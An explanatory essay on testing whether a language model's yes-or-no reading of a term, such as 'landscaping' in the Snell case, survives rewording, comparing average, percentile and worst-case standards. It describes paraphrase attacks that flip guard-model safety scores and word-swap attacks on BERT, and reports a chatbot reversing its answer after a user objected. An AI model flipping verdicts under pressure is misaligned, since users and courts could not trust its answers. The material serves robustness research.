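# Can agreement across paraphrases certify how a language model reads a term?

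## What it means to certify how a model reads a term

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them whether a word applies to a particular case. For example, someone might ask whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, or whether a message is deceptive. A model may answer "yes" to most phrasings of such a question and "no" to a few others that mean the same thing. Certifying how a model reads a term means stating, with evidence, how far its answer holds when the question is reworded.

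The trampoline question comes from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, an insurance dispute that a US federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), decided against the policyholder. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden "cap". After a lawsuit over a child's injury, he sought coverage under his insurance policy, which covered "landscaping" without defining it. The court avoided interpreting the word by relying on Snell's insurance application, in which he had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

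Judge Kevin Newsom had already spent hours on the word, and he wrote a separate opinion about it. US courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which is the meaning a typical speaker of the language would take from the text. Newsom couldn't get one test from dictionaries, such as whether landscaping must be natural or must be for looks, and photographs of the site gave him only a gut feeling that the trampoline work wasn't landscaping. So a clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" The reply to the second question began with "Yes". Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, gave a similar definition but hedged on the trampoline. It answered yes under a broad definition and no under a narrow one about plants, and concluded that it was "a matter of opinion". Newsom's view on whether such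 tools could help courts was "a pretty firm 'maybe'", and he decided that the general question had been the better one to ask.

Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*. Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court, upheld a sentencing increase for a man who had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier. The increase applies if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court's earlier decisions compelled the result. Newsom, again writing separately, asked ChatGPT and then Claude for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". When he asked Claude a second time, the answer was slightly different, which unsettled him. He then asked three models the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found a "common core" in them: restraint requires tangible force, through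 bodily contact or some device.

*Colorado Lawyer*, the Colorado bar's journal, was still presenting both opinions to practitioners in August 2026. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have also used chatbots to interpret law.

The same question matters to AI developers, because they write rules for their models in ordinary words such as "harmful" and "deceptive". A model that applies such a rule, or a second model that screens the first one's output, must in effect decide whether the word covers each case, and nobody reads most of those decisions. Offices have also used models to make cruder decisions of this kind. Techdirt describes how a man named Fox sorted grants by giving ChatGPT short descriptions of them, asking "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and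 inclusion), and telling it to begin with "Yes" or "No". Some of those grants lost their funding. We can't tell from the answers alone whether "Is the following about DEI?" would have picked out the same grants.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), a critique by three law professors of the judicial experiments, gives the example of "have a nice", after which one older OpenAI model put 47.7% on "day" and 9.8% on "weekend". Software then picks a token, usually at random and weighted by adjusted versions of these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The "Yes" that Newsom's clerk received was one of many replies the model could have produced.

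Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If a token i has probability p_i at temperature 1, then at temperature T the software draws it with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" are in play, at 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.5 "Yes" rises to about 69%, at 0.1 to about 98%, and at zero the software simply takes the likelier token every time. A low temperature can therefore make a near tie look like unanimity, with no change at all in the model. Newsom, who used the free chat pages, could not adjust the setting. One of his clerks later ran the question at temperature zero through a developers' interface and got much the same definition.

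Recording only the typed question also leaves out part of the model's input. Waldon and colleagues explain that a chatbot puts a hidden "system prompt" before the user's words, that the developer can change this prompt without notice, and that the chatbot may carry over material from earlier chats.

There are two common ways to turn the probabilities into a yes or a no. The quicker one is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token and take the larger. This needs no repeated runs, but it requires access to the probabilities and ignores the rest of the reply. The words around the decisive token can also change which answer is more likely, as Grimmelmann and colleagues found when they tested models on a prenuptial agreement. The dispute was whether a first or a second divorce filing fixed the length of the marriage. In a GPT-3.5 model's possible replies, "first" was twice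 as likely as "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When forced to choose between options A and B, GPT-3.5 put about 91% on A whichever filing A stood for. GPT-4 models seemed to depend less on the order, but they often produced neither letter. All of these models are now old and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a token's probability always depends on the text before it.

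The other way is to let the model write its reply and then sort the text into yes or no. This is closer to what a user sees, but it needs a sorting rule, and the choice of rule can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whose study Waldon and colleagues summarise, put Newsom's *Snell* prompt to ChatGPT 100 times. They counted 68 plain yeses, 18 replies to the effect of "could be, but not in the traditional sense", and 14 that attached conditions. Agreement is 100% if every reply that allows the label counts as a yes, but 68% if only the plain yeses count. From here on, "verdict" means the yes or no that such a rule produces. Whoever runs a test should fix the rule before the first query.

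### Asking again and asking differently

Resampling means giving a model the same wording again, and it tests the random variation in the output. Rewording changes the text of the question while keeping what it asks, and it tests whether the output depends on the wording. Suppose q(w) is the probability that wording w gets a "yes". Resampling w improves the estimate of q(w), but no number of runs on w directly measures q for a different wording.

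Newsom's thirty queries, ten to each of three models, all used the same wording, as did the clerk's extra run at temperature zero. The common core is therefore evidence that the three models, given that exact string, produce definitions of similar substance from run to run. It is not evidence of how they would answer a differently worded question, such as "What does it mean to physically restrain someone?" In his *Snell* opinion, Newsom had advised users to try different prompts and report the range of results, but he did not do this in *Deleon*.

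The thirty answers were also only definitions. None of them addresses whether a cashier at gunpoint is physically restrained; Newsom applied the definitions to that case himself. That step isn't trivial, because the first of Claude's ten answers, in the appendix to *Deleon*, lists blocking someone's path as an example, and this can be done without touching the person or using any device.

Newsom was reassured by the small variations, because a survey of English speakers would also produce answers that vary slightly around a shared centre. Lee and Egbert object, in a passage that Grimmelmann and colleagues quote, that repeated runs resemble one person answering the same question many times, not a population. The objection looks right, because raising or lowering the temperature widens or narrows the spread of answers without any change in the speakers of English.

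Resampling can still expose a problem. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two landscaping questions, unchanged, to ChatGPT-3.5, they got the opposite answer, that the trampoline installation "is not typically considered landscaping". This happened partly because the model's reply to the first question became part of the input to the second, so chance differences in how it worded the definition changed how likely it was to count the installation as landscaping.

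They then also varied the wording, which had stayed the same across the thirty queries. They ran a GPT-3.5 model 1,000 times on Newsom's questions and got 12.4% yes, 7.8% no and the rest noncommittal. A casual version ("whats landscaping mean?", followed by an equally casual trampoline question) got 6.6% yes and 42.4% no. Among replies that said yes or no, the share of yeses fell from about 61% to about 13%. The margins of error were around two or three percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap, and no number of runs on Newsom's wording alone would have revealed it. The result is limited because it comes from one old model and one pair of wordings, and most replies took no side. But Waldon and colleagues, who edited Newsom's questions by hand, and Jonathan Choi, in a much larger paraphrase study, also found that answers can change with the wording.

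### What a certificate has to state

Suppose the reference wording is "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" and a model's verdict is yes. The permitted set contains all wordings that count as asking the same question. "Is a trampoline a plant?" is outside it. Most people would accept that "Does putting in an in-ground trampoline count as landscaping?" asks the same thing, but whether it belongs in the set is open to argument, and someone has to decide. A flip is a wording in the permitted set that gets the opposite verdict, which here is no.

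Nobody can try every wording, so a tester needs a rule for drawing some of them, for instance asking another model for paraphrases or picking at random from a list that lawyers have written. That rule is the sampling distribution. Two quite different claims are now available. Write v(w) for the verdict on wording w, w₀ for the reference wording, P for the permitted set and D for the sampling distribution:

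- average agreement is the probability, for a wording w drawn from D, that v(w) = v(w₀);
- worst-case stability holds if v(w) = v(w₀) for every w in P.

Average agreement can be high when a few wordings disagree, but worst-case stability requires that none do. If 10 of 1,000 permitted wordings flip the verdict and each wording is equally likely to be drawn, average agreement is 99%, but worst-case stability fails. A tester who draws twenty wordings has about an 82% chance of seeing no flip. Average agreement can even be 100% while flips remain in the permitted set, if the sampling distribution never produces them. For example, a paraphrasing model that writes only tidy English will never produce a wording like "whats landscaping mean?"

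The two claims are easy to confuse because words like "robust" and "consistent" fit both. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two law professors who favour using models to interpret contracts, put twenty variations of a legal question to several models and charted the yes and no answers. A chart like that can support a statement about an average over similar variations, but not a lawyer's claim in court that the model reads the clause this way however one asks. The difference matters in litigation because the person choosing the wording may want a particular answer and needs only one wording that produces it.

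A certificate is a guarantee about verdicts that specifies its permitted set, the standard it meets (average, worst-case or something between), its confidence level and the model version. It includes the version because a successor model can reverse the result. On the prenuptial agreement, the OpenAI model that Arbel and Hoffman used favoured "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues checked, OpenAI had withdrawn that model, and its replacement favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1 under otherwise identical conditions.

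### Stable is not the same as correct

A program that always answers "yes" would classify trampolines and parked cars as landscaping. It would also pass every test of stability, average or worst-case, because no rewording could change its answer. GPT-3.5's tendency to choose option A regardless of the question is a milder, real example.

Checking whether a stable verdict is right requires comparing it with something outside the model. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams used Kevin Tobia's survey of 2,800 English speakers on the meaning of statutory terms. Grimmelmann and colleagues report that three of Engel and McAdams's four ways of querying ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo gave results that diverged significantly from the survey. One can dispute whether surveys are the right standard for legal language. Newsom relied instead on his own sense of how people talk, which the model's answers "squared with".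 That is a weak check because it gives no guidance when the model and the judge disagree.

His *Snell* opinion contains a small example of the gap. In parts of the American South and Midland, a "toboggan" is a knitted cap. When asked for the word's ordinary meaning, ChatGPT described only the sled. It might well give the same answer however the question was worded, and a court reading a Southern clothing contract would then have a stable but wrong answer.

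The two properties are connected in one way. If a question has a single right answer and two wordings both ask that question, opposite verdicts cannot both be correct, so a flip proves that at least one is wrong. Without a flip, the verdicts could still all be wrong. The inference from a flip is weaker when it is unclear whether the word applies, as Bard's "matter of opinion" suggested for the trampoline, because there may be no right verdict.

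## Choosing between an average, a high-percentile and a worst-case standard

Several standards lie between average agreement, which tolerates a few flips, and worst-case stability, which tolerates none. Researchers developed most of them for image classifiers, to study whether small pixel changes alter the label. The definitions also work for language if permitted rewordings replace the pixel changes. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) states one of them for any kind of input and alteration, not just images.

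### The standards in symbols

For one term applied to one case, let the flip rate f be the probability that a wording drawn from the sampling distribution D reverses the reference verdict:

f = P_{w∼D}[v(w) ≠ v(w₀)].

Average agreement for a single term is 1 − f. For a list of terms, it is the mean of 1 − f across them. Worst-case stability requires v(w) = v(w₀) for every w in the permitted set P.

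Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a threshold between the average and worst-case standards. A verdict meets their standard at tolerance ρ if f ≤ ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the wordings that flip the verdict may have a total probability of at most 1%. They compare each prediction with the correct label, whereas a certificate of stability compares it with the reference verdict. A model's score on a list of terms is the share that meet the threshold, so a very unstable term counts as a failure however steady the others are. Setting ρ = 0 gives a standard close to the worst case but weaker, because it rules out only the flips that D can produce.

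The same idea works on a graded scale. Let the loss ℓ(w) be the probability that the model gives the contrary answer to wording w. Robey and colleagues take the smallest number u such that ℓ(w) exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the wordings. For ρ = 0.01, this is the 99th percentile of the loss, so theirs is a high-percentile standard.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had earlier connected the two extremes with a sliding scale:

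(E_{w∼D}[ℓ(w)^q])^(1/q).

The exponent q in this formula is unrelated to the probability q(w) of a "yes". At q = 1 the formula gives the mean loss, and as q grows it gives more weight to the largest losses and approaches the maximum. Suppose nine of ten equally likely wordings get the contrary answer with probability 0.1 and the tenth gets it with probability 0.9. The formula then gives 0.18 at q = 1, 0.71 at q = 10 and 0.88 at q = 100, and it approaches 0.9 as q grows further. If the loss is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to f^(1/q), which for a single term is only the flip rate f on another scale.

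Robey and colleagues object that no clear relation connects a value of q to what the model will do, so q is hard to choose or interpret. This objection seems decisive for a certificate, because a judge can understand "at most 1% of these wordings reverse the answer" but could make little use of "0.71 at q = 10". The loss is also hard to estimate when q is large. On a network that reads handwritten digits, Rice and colleagues set q at 1,000 and estimated the loss from 2,000 random alterations, which gave 0.27. A method that steers towards damaging alterations gave 4.46, and a direct attack reached 11.6. Near the worst-case end, random paraphrases would probably make a language model look better than it is in the same way.

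All of these formulas except worst-case stability take D as known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replaced the single distribution with a family F of distributions and took the lowest agreement that any member gives:

min_{D∈F} P_{w∼D}[v(w) = v(w₀)].

They proved that this minimum is never higher than the average under any member of the family and never lower than the worst-case score. If F contains every possible distribution, the minimum equals the worst case, because some member puts all its probability on a flip. A smaller family is more useful. Suppose agreement on the trampoline question is 99% over the wordings that lawyers would use and 80% over those that homeowners would type. The minimum is 80%, and agreement over any mixture of the two groups is at least that high, so the tester doesn't need to know how many of the users will be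 lawyers.

The gap can be large. When Wang and colleagues added uniform random noise to small photographs, one network kept its label on 97% of the pictures it had classified correctly. It kept 76% under a noise distribution fitted to do as much damage as possible, and about 65% under another fitted distribution that varied only with the picture's correct label. The worst case may be lower still, since the fitting procedure could have missed a more damaging distribution.

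Under the last standard, a verdict is stable against a given search procedure at a budget of B queries if the procedure finds no flip within B queries. If the procedure involves chance, the certificate should also state the probability of its finding one. Saying that a verdict survived a search means very little without stating the budget. On the same network, Wang and colleagues ran searches that follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the error fastest. About 87% of labels survived one step, 3.1% survived three steps and 0.05% survived ten. The three searches did not share all their settings, and someone searching over wordings usually has no gradient to follow, so these figures don't indicate how quickly a language model's verdict would flip.

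### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each judge 100 terms, first in a reference wording and then in ten equally likely rewordings. For each model, 50 of the 1,000 verdicts on rewordings differ from the verdict on the reference wording. One model, Clustered, changes 5 verdicts on each of 10 terms, while the other, Scattered, changes 1 verdict on each of 50 terms.

| Standard | Clustered | Scattered |
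|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Terms with no flip in any wording | 90 | 50 |
| Terms on which at most one wording in ten flips (ρ = 0.1) | 90 | 100 |
| Sliding scale at q = 2, mean over terms (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Terms flipped, on average, by someone who tries two random wordings | 7.8 | 10 |
| Terms flipped, on average, by someone who tries five random wordings | 10 | 25 |

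Which model is more stable depends on the standard. If no flips are allowed, Clustered passes on 90 terms and Scattered on 50. If up to one wording in ten may flip, Scattered passes on every term, while Clustered still fails on the ten terms that flip on about half of wordings. A searcher who tries one random wording per term flips five terms on average with either model, and the averages differ only when the searcher gets more tries.

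Two testers who both report an average could get different figures from the same data, because an average can be calculated in more than one way. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on training models to answer more consistently, measures the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of the same item get the same label. If n_c of V wordings get label c, this is Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1)). This measure needs no reference wording. A term with a five-to-five split scores 44% and a term with a nine-to-one split scores 80%, so over all 100 terms Clustered gets 94.4% and Scattered gets 90%.

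Comparing wordings with one another can hide the problem altogether. If the flips fall evenly, each of the ten wordings flips five verdicts and scores 95% with both models, and a tester who looked only at those scores would conclude that wording makes no difference. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of this goes on in four real models. For each example, Sadrieh took the gap between the best and the worst score that any wording achieved, and averaged these gaps over the examples to get the local span. The global span is the gap between the best and the worst wording after averaging each wording's scores over all examples. It can't exceed the local span, and the fraction

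1 − global span / local span

is the share of the variation on single examples that no fixed ranking of wordings explains.

If flips were evenly spread, this fraction would be 100%. In Sadrieh's experiments it averaged 54%, and it exceeded 70% on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Sadrieh scored correctness and did not use a reference verdict, so an example that a model always gets wrong looks perfectly stable. Sadrieh therefore also reported the variation on only those examples that the model got right in at least one wording. Someone testing how a model reads terms has the same reason to keep the verdicts for each term as well as the totals.

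### Who picks the wording

Which standard to use should depend mainly on who will choose the wording and what that person wants. Raman and colleagues describe two opponents. One searches all the alterations for the most damaging, and the other, a "lazy adversary", picks one at random.

Most people who ask whether a trampoline is landscaping gain nothing from phrasing the question a particular way, so their wordings are close to random draws. If average agreement is 99%, a service that answers a million such questions will give about 10,000 verdicts that differ from those of the reference wording, and its operator can decide whether that is acceptable. A policyholder with a single claim has reason to want a stricter standard, because an average of 99% over a hundred terms can include one term on which every rewording flips the verdict. A threshold on each term would reveal it.

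An average is also less informative when one official writes a single question and applies it to every case, as Fox did with the grants. If all 50 of Scattered's flips fell on the same wording, nine officials in ten would see no reversals and the tenth would see 50, although the expected number would still be five.

Litigants have a stake in the verdict, and they can try many wordings and show the court only the one that worked. If 1% of wordings flip the verdict, a litigant who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding a flip. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a flip rate of about 1 in 2,000, and a litigant who learns from each reply may do better than random. A persistent questioner may not even need a new wording. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a US law blog, the writers describe getting a "Yes" from a chatbot, telling it that they thought this was incorrect, asking the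 same question again and getting a "No". A certificate about wordings would cover such pressure only if its permitted set included earlier messages in the chat.

Users who want a model to find that their request isn't "harmful" are in a similar position. They usually can't change the developer's question, but they write the description of the case and can rewrite it until the verdict changes. Worst-case stability is the right ideal against people like these. A guarantee over every wording is much harder to get than a budgeted search, so a tester can run the search instead, with B at least as large as the budget a motivated person would use.

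A developer who certifies a model before release has a different problem, which is not knowing who the users will be. The casual version of Newsom's questions, which tipped an old GPT-3.5 model towards "no", was written the way some people ordinarily type, so such wording can appear without an adversary. A family of distributions suits this case, with one for each kind of user the developer can foresee. The family has to stay well short of including every distribution, because that would bring back the worst-case standard.

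### The case against demanding no flips

Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case standards give far too much weight to a few rare alterations, and that models trained to meet them get worse at ordinary inputs. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained their network against deliberate attacks, the share of labels that stayed the same under a strong attack rose from 0% to 52%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 88% to 72%. Training a language model to answer more consistently might likewise worsen its judgment. In the extreme case, the model would always answer "yes".

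This loss of accuracy comes from training a model to meet the standard, not from measuring a finished model against it. A looser standard doesn't always make training easier. Raman and colleagues proved that for any tolerance ρ below 1, there is a family of classifiers that is very simple by the usual measure but can't be learned reliably by methods that must pick a member of the family. However much data such a method gets, it can't be relied on to find a classifier close to the best one at that tolerance.

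Another complaint about the gap between the best and the worst wording is that it is "highly sensitive to outliers", which is why *Flip-Flop Consistency* leaves it out. That is a good reason when comparing training methods, since one unusual wording could decide the ranking. But the unusual wording matters in a lawsuit, because the other side will put it in evidence.

Perhaps no reader, human or machine, would pass a worst-case test. Survey researchers have known for decades that equivalent questions can draw different answers from people, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the parallel with models. To test the comparison, Li, Papay and Klinger, in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), varied the instructions for labelling tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, and gave the versions to five open models and to people recruited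 online. Both groups' answers shifted when the instructions offered a different set of labels or a different label format. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the people less than the models.

These results give the objection only partial support. A new set of labels arguably changes the question, so many testers would leave it out of the permitted set. People did better with typing errors, which plainly belong in that set. The study compares groups and can't show whether an individual reader would change their answer, because each person saw only one version of the instructions for a given task. The models were also small or mid-sized by present standards, the largest having 70 billion parameters.

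The objection has more force for unclear terms. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a model's answers generally vary more across prompts when people disagree about the text, although the strength and even the direction of the link differed between models. If people split evenly on whether a trampoline is landscaping, it seems unreasonable to demand that a model always give the same answer. One reply is to apply the worst-case standard only to cases on which people agree. Another is that a court needs to know that an answer depends on the phrasing, even if a human reader would have wavered too.

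### The case against averages

A tester can raise average agreement by sampling mostly easy paraphrases. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested several rewordings of one text-labelling prompt, all meant to preserve its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses gave results that differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. A tester who used only synonym swaps would have reported that the model was stable.

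Adding trivial paraphrases can also inflate the average. Suppose 10 of 100 varied wordings flip the verdict, for an average agreement of 90%. Adding 900 copies that differ only in punctuation, none of which flips the verdict, raises the average to 99%. A worst-case standard would still count the ten flips.

High averages can also hide large differences between models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network kept 97.2% of its labels under uniform noise, and a network trained against attacks kept 99.8%. A strong attack changed all of the ordinary network's labels but only about half of the other network's.

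Those who choose the distribution of paraphrases may well have a stake in the score. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warns that judges who rely on models risk handing interpretation to "actors with incentives to manipulate judicial outcomes". A company that certifies its own model can benefit from a lenient test without manipulating anything, just by using whatever paraphrases are easiest to generate.

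Defenders of averages can answer that worst-case searches can be abused in the same way, since a weak search finds nothing and looks like success. A random sample gives an estimate with a margin of error for the distribution it came from, and readers can inspect that distribution if the tester publishes it before the first query. This guards against padding and against convenient choices made after the results are in, but not against a published distribution that is too easy. To address that problem, the tester can sort the rewordings into groups, such as synonym swaps, restructured clauses and casual typing, and report the agreement in each. The headline figure should be the lowest of these, which is Wang and colleagues' minimum over a family small enough to list.

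## Deciding which rewordings ask the same question

Any test of whether a model's verdict is stable depends on which rewordings are permitted, so a tester can change the result by permitting different ones, without changing the model. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, trained BERT, an older language model, to sort news articles by topic. They then ran programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until the topic label changes. One program succeeded on 79% of the articles it attacked, but on only 21% when the researchers required each new word to reach a minimum score on an automatic measure of similarity to the old one.

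If the set of paraphrases includes wordings that change the question, the tester wrongly faults the model for responding to a real difference. If it leaves out wordings that people would naturally use, the tester misses any flips among them. Adding wordings can break worst-case stability but never create it, while average agreement can rise or fall. Anyone who wants a model to pass a worst-case test therefore has a motive to keep the set small.

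### Five grades of rewording

The table lists five kinds of change to a reference wording, roughly from least to most disputable. The reference wording is "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'? Answer yes or no."

| Change | Example | What someone could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped answer order | "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'? Answer no or yes." | Very little |
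| Logical equivalent | "Do you disagree that installing an in-ground trampoline is 'landscaping'?" | Whether "no" expresses agreement |
| Lexical paraphrase | "Does putting in an in-ground trampoline count as 'landscaping'?" | Whether "count as" sets a looser test than "is" |
| Added irrelevant sentence | "The house has a blue front door. Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" | Whether the sentence is irrelevant |
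| Changed presupposition | "Is installing playground equipment, such as an in-ground trampoline, 'landscaping'?" | Whether the trampoline is playground equipment |

In the "disagree" version, a "no" logically counts as a yes to the reference wording. But a reply such as "No, that isn't landscaping" begins with "No" and still rejects the label, so a rule that looks only at the first word would wrongly score it as a yes.

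A model may also favour one answer word whatever the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on more than 37,975 question variations and found that they leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people in surveys tend to agree with what a question asserts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the favoured answer depends on the model. A model that answers "no" to both the reference wording and the "disagree" version has contradicted itself. This is a genuine flip, but it is stronger evidence of the model's tendency to answer "no" than of how it reads "landscaping".

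An added sentence leaves the words of the question intact but can still change its meaning, because hearers usually assume that a speaker had some reason for mentioning a fact. Mentioning that a door is blue is unlikely to cause this problem, but adding "The owner bought the trampoline at a garden centre" could, because it might bear on whether the work was part of doing up the garden.

The last example in the table assumes that the trampoline was playground equipment. That point mattered in *Snell*, and the parties might well contest it, so the question belongs in the permitted set only if they agree on the description.

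### What a wording suggests to a hearer

The truth conditions of a yes-or-no question are the circumstances in which "yes" is the correct answer. Two questions can have the same truth conditions and still affect a sensible hearer differently. For example, adding "really" before "count" in "Does installing an in-ground trampoline count as 'landscaping'?" keeps the truth conditions the same but suggests that the asker doubts that it counts.

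Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, made this difference precise. Two wordings are information equivalent if knowing which one the speaker picked lets a hearer infer nothing relevant to the choice. Their reference entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of beef, which people rate more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The percentages are logically equivalent, but speakers tend to mention whichever attribute stands out to them. When two research teams have the same record, people are more likely to describe a team by its success rate if it is generally impressive than if it is generally incompetent. A listener who rates the team more highly on hearing "success" may therefore be drawing a reasonable inference.

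Leong (2017) describes two less flattering explanations. "Lean" may call up favourable associations, or it may lead people to look for favourable evidence first and so find more of it. On either account the shift is a bias, because neither the associations nor the order of search has anything to do with how good the beef is.

A tester can permit all wordings with the same truth conditions, or only those that are also information equivalent. The wider set seems right when the question is what a word means. An asker's doubts about "landscaping" are at best weak evidence of how English speakers use it, and a court would not want the answer to depend on them. The narrower set is easier to defend when the wording could carry information about the facts of the case. A tester can certify both, as long as the certificate reports them separately and labels each.

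### Making and filtering paraphrases

Testers who need thousands of paraphrases usually ask a model for candidates and then filter them. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce about 5,000 rewordings of instructions for two collections of test tasks. They asked it either to rephrase an instruction or to describe the task and then write new instructions for it, in one call or in three. An annotator read all the rewordings and accepted 90% for one collection and 84% for the other. A second annotator checked 375 and mostly agreed, although agreement beyond chance was moderate on the second collection (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect). The annotators checked that each instruction was coherent and relevant to the task, which is a looser requirement than asking exactly the same question.

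A filter that takes less effort is another model that judges whether two texts mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used one to test guard models, which score another model's replies for safety. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote paraphrases of each reply and also judged which ones preserved the meaning. Using one model for both jobs is risky because it may miss the same distinction when writing and when judging.

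They report in the main text that the judge reached over 90% precision on "high-similarity pairs", where precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent. According to the appendix, they tested the judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5, and treated a score of 4 or more as equivalent. By that standard, precision was 64%, and the judge accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs. Keeping only answers to which the judge gave at least 98% probability raised precision to 92%, but the judge then accepted just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. Precision also passed 90% when a score of 3 counted as equivalent. Even sentences with a score of 4 can differ slightly in meaning, and a slight difference may be enough to change the correct answer.

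The share of false paraphrases in their experiments may not have been 36%, because only about a quarter of the benchmark pairs were equivalent, and a model that tries to paraphrase presumably does better than that. The judge's error rates on different kinds of pairs, calculated from the counts in the appendix, are more useful. Of 607 pairs that people scored below 2.5, the judge wrongly accepted 8, or about 1%. Of 434 pairs scored from 2.5 up to 4, it wrongly accepted 100, or 23%. So the judge rejects nearly all sentences that plainly differ but accepts many more near misses, which are the errors a paraphrasing model is likely to make.

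Some of the published paraphrases seem to differ slightly in meaning. One guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Pinneri and Louizos present these as equivalent, but only the second presupposes that the conversation is unsafe. In another pair, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let in people who have permission. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, and a guard model could be right to score the two differently. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked two small sets of paraphrases by hand. Scores varied within those too, so filter errors are unlikely to explain everything they found.

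Two-way entailment is a stricter filter. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two statements pass the filter if each entails the other. To apply it to questions, the tester turns each question into the statement that a "yes" answer asserts, or a "no" answer for the "disagree" version. The filter rejects the playground example, because installing a trampoline could be landscaping even if a trampoline were not playground equipment. It accepts the rewording with "really", because it checks only truth conditions.

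In practice a model usually judges the entailment, and its judgment may also depend on how its prompt is worded. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models the same pairs of sentences under prompts that emphasised entailment, contradiction or uncertainty, and the prompts changed the labels. A tester who relies on such a filter should therefore keep its prompt fixed and publish it.

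The remaining option is to ask human raters, whose answers also depend on how the tester asks the question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking explicitly whether a change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and setting a minimum average score. Hauser and colleagues add that raters should see the changed passage itself, because people who compare two long texts tend to call them similar without checking the details. The choice of minimum score affects how many rewordings pass. When Hauser and colleagues asked about word swaps on a seven-point scale, 24% of one program's swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree") but only 12% averaged above 6 ("agree"). The raters should not see the model's verdicts, for reasons given below.

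### Why a search makes filter errors worse

Suppose a model generates 10,000 candidates that all change the question, and a filter wrongly admits 2% of them, or 200 false paraphrases. Suppose the filter also admits 9,800 genuine paraphrases. If the tested model gives the same verdict on every genuine paraphrase and the opposite verdict on all 200 false ones, it is perfectly stable on the question that the tester meant to ask.

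A tester who samples at random will measure an average agreement of about 98%, which is wrong by two percentage points. A tester who searches for a flip will probably find one, since even 100 random tries have an 87% chance of success, but every flip found will be false. The filter is therefore accurate enough for estimating the average but not for testing the worst case.

Mizrahi and colleagues saw the dilution in practice. When they removed the 10% to 16% of instructions that the annotator had rejected, the ranking of models barely changed, whether by average score or by score on each model's best instruction. They concluded that nobody needs to check the paraphrases by hand. This seems fair for those two measures, because a garbled instruction is unlikely to be a model's best. The conclusion doesn't extend to a worst-case test, because a garbled instruction could easily be the one on which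 a model scores lowest.

Pinneri and Louizos's measure falls between sampling and searching. It counts a reply as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite label. With 20 paraphrases per reply, if 2% of the paraphrases were false and all of those got the opposite label, about a third of the replies would look unstable, even if the guard model gave every genuine paraphrase the same label as the original reply.

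The word-swapping programs combine a determined search with a loose filter. Hauser and colleagues took 100 swaps in context from each of four programs and asked people whether each swap preserved the meaning. If a share p of swaps is valid, a text with i independent swaps is entirely valid with probability p^i. At 24%, the best rate among the four programs, that is about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each successful attack, they estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks changed the meaning. The programs also tended to choose replacement words with low similarity scores, which people were least likely to accept.

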